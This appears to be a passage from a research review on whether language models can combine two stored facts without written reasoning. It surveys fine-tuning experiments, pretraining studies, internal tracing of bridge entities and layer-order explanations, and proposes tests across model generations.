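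Balesni and colleagues had tried something similar with two invented facts. They rewarded the model for having the bridge entity in its internal states, which worked on the training questions but didn't carry over to new ones. According to Shi, the reward targeted the wrong internal state, pulling the model towards either the state that makes it output a word or the word's raw input encoding, neither of which the second lookup uses.

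The result most relevant to differences between generations comes from retraining a model on facts it already knew. Shi took chains in which Qwen2.5-7B knew both facts and retrained it on the first one with LEGIBLE. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%. How often a model combines facts it already knows can therefore change by more than 30 points depending only on how it stores one of them.

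This makes Greenblatt's guess about Gemini 3 Pro and award winners more plausible, but it doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro stores those facts differently from other models. Developers don't normally train models with a penalty like Shi's, and it is unclear which features of ordinary pretraining would have the same effect.

More parameters helped only modestly in these tests. With the original facts, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 61%, compared with 54% for the 7-billion version. LEGIBLE raised the smaller model's score by more than those 7 percentage points, even though the model had to combine newly taught facts.

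### Two hops over facts in the prompt

The pretraining runs in *Physics of Language Models* show that small models have trouble with two-hop questions even when the prompt contains the facts, at least straight after pretraining. This suggests that storing facts is not the whole problem.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. The results became public in December 2025, and he published the paper in November 2026. Each seven-sentence task gives the birth years of three people, then links each of three other people to one of them by a shared birth year. For example, if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model has to complete a sentence about Bob with 1987.

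When a short prompt stated the year directly, every model with a trillion tokens of training got at least 99% right. On the two-hop version, nearly all of them stayed within five points of the 33.3% expected from guessing. The exceptions were the standard transformers with 8 billion parameters, which reached about 50%. If they guessed whenever they couldn't work out the answer, the share they worked out was

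(0.50 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 25%

Inserting 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements removed most of the advantage. The same transformers still found a directly stated year at least 99.5% of the time despite that much unrelated text, so it interfered mainly with the second step.

A low score at one point in training may be a poor predictor of later scores. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tend to guess at random when a prompt contains distracting statements. They then trained a three-layer transformer on the task. It also guessed among the candidates for a long time, and then its accuracy jumped to 100%. It was trained only on such problems, so a model trained on web text might improve much later or more gradually.

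The control for ImplicitHop showed that larger models do learn this skill. The three open models in that test differ from Allen-Zhu's in size, in amount of training text and in having had further training after pretraining, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference.

Allen-Zhu recommends putting reasoning examples into the training data early, because skills that are missing after pretraining can be hard to add later. If developers have done this in recent years, it could explain some of the improvement in newer models, but his experiments did not test this explanation.

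### Tracing the two lookups

Internal measurements can also show which of the two lookups improves as models grow. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested each lookup separately in Llama 2 models of three sizes. For the first, they checked whether an indirect description, such as "the performer of *Imagine*", activated the model's internal representation of John Lennon. For the second, they strengthened that representation and checked whether the model's answer about the performer's spouse moved closer to its answer about Lennon's spouse.

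Larger models showed stronger evidence of the first lookup but not of the second. In the 7-billion-parameter model, strengthening the trace of the bridge entity had the expected effect in at most 64% of cases, where chance would be 50%. The rate was much higher for a few types of question, such as those asking for the president of the country with a given national anthem, where it was between 82% and 89% at every model size. Relatively strong evidence of the second lookup appeared in at most 19% of question types.

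These results agree with Press and colleagues' findings in the GPT-3 family, where larger models improved faster on single facts than on two-hop questions, so the compositionality gap did not shrink. Khandelwal and Pavlick later found that the gap did shrink with size in Llama 3. Something other than size may have changed between Llama 2 and Llama 3, or the difference may come from the questions, since half of their tasks weren't about facts.

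In internal measurements of the first lookup for SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues found a trace of the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year. The very low scores on year questions therefore seem to begin with the first lookup. If that lookup keeps improving with model size, later models would have the most room to improve on year questions.

Failing to find a trace of the bridge entity is weaker evidence than finding one, because each method finds only certain kinds of representation. Shi used the logit lens on 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B could recall. An entity was among the ten most likely words 78% of the time when the text named it, but at most 0.1% of the time when a question only described it. The same model combined about half of its original facts in the main test, so it must often have held the bridge entity in a form that the logit lens can't translate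 into a word.

Yang and colleagues also tested saved copies of the open model OLMo 7B from different stages of pretraining. It learned single facts first and became able to combine them later. The eight-layer model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* developed in the same order. This order partly follows from the definition of latent composability, which counts only questions whose two facts the model already knows. But the delay suggests that a model can keep getting better at combining facts after learning them, so longer training could raise two-hop accuracy without raising single-fact accuracy.

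### Does the order of layers explain the failures?

Many of these explanations start from the idea that a model looks up the first fact in earlier layers and the second in later ones. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues provided some of the best evidence for this in *Hopping Too Late*. They studied questions such as the one about *Imagine* and found that a model often identifies the bridge entity correctly but too late to use it. When they copied the internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one, the model could answer some of the questions it had got wrong.

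To test this idea, Balesni and colleagues forced Llama 3 8B to store the first invented fact in earlier layers than the second. This should have removed the obstacle, but accuracy without written reasoning did not improve. Storing the facts in the right order is evidently not enough, at least when they are learned through fine-tuning.

The two results are compatible if a model needs the bridge entity both early enough and in a usable form. Copying a state to an earlier layer fixes the timing for natural facts, which the model may already store in a usable form. Forcing the storage order fixes the timing for invented facts, but they are still not in a usable form. Shi's results support this explanation, since the correct internal state restored the answer at middle layers but not at late ones.

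In January 2026, researchers also disputed that the hops follow the order of the layers at all. If an answer becomes detectable before the bridge entity, the model may be using a shortcut, or the detection method may pick up some entities later than others. Either way, the simple calculation in which facts sit at random layers and two-hop recall succeeds half the time is at best a rough guide to real models.

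### From small models to the frontier

The models in these experiments are much smaller than those whose scores rose. The largest that Johnston and Belrose trained had 15 million parameters, and Shi's largest had 14 billion. GPT-4o is the main exception, but Balesni and colleagues could only fine-tune it through OpenAI's service and count its correct answers. They didn't give it the test with one natural fact.

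Model size could change these conclusions. Small models trained close to their storage limit can't store both memorised answers and a second copy of each fact, while a frontier model may have room for both. Johnston and Belrose say it is unclear whether large models run into such limits. The 8-billion-parameter models in *Physics of Language Models* had only just begun to combine facts, and a study that stopped at 3 billion parameters would have found no sign of this ability.

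Balesni and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found genuine two-hop reasoning alongside shortcuts. This shows that a deployed model can use the bridge entity. But the same model scored very low on Greenblatt's questions, so having the mechanism doesn't mean that a model can apply it to most facts. Later models may have improved because they can apply the mechanism to more facts.

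Researchers could use the experiment with Nadia and Scala to test this across generations, because it needs only invented first facts and natural second ones. They could teach the same invented facts to successive models from one company and measure how often each combines them with facts it already knows. Associations between the first entity and the answer couldn't inflate the scores of newer models. But fine-tuning services may store facts in different ways, and Shi's results show how much the form of storage matters. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini on the invented facts even with a chain of thought.

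Putting the invented facts in the prompt would avoid fine-tuning. A prompt could list the favourite programming languages of 20 fictional people and ask the model to name the creator of Nadia's favourite language without writing out any reasoning. Finding her language in the prompt would be easier than recalling a fact from memory, so the scores would not be comparable with those on natural facts. The test would still show whether newer models have become better at using natural facts in the second step, and anyone with access to the models could run it.
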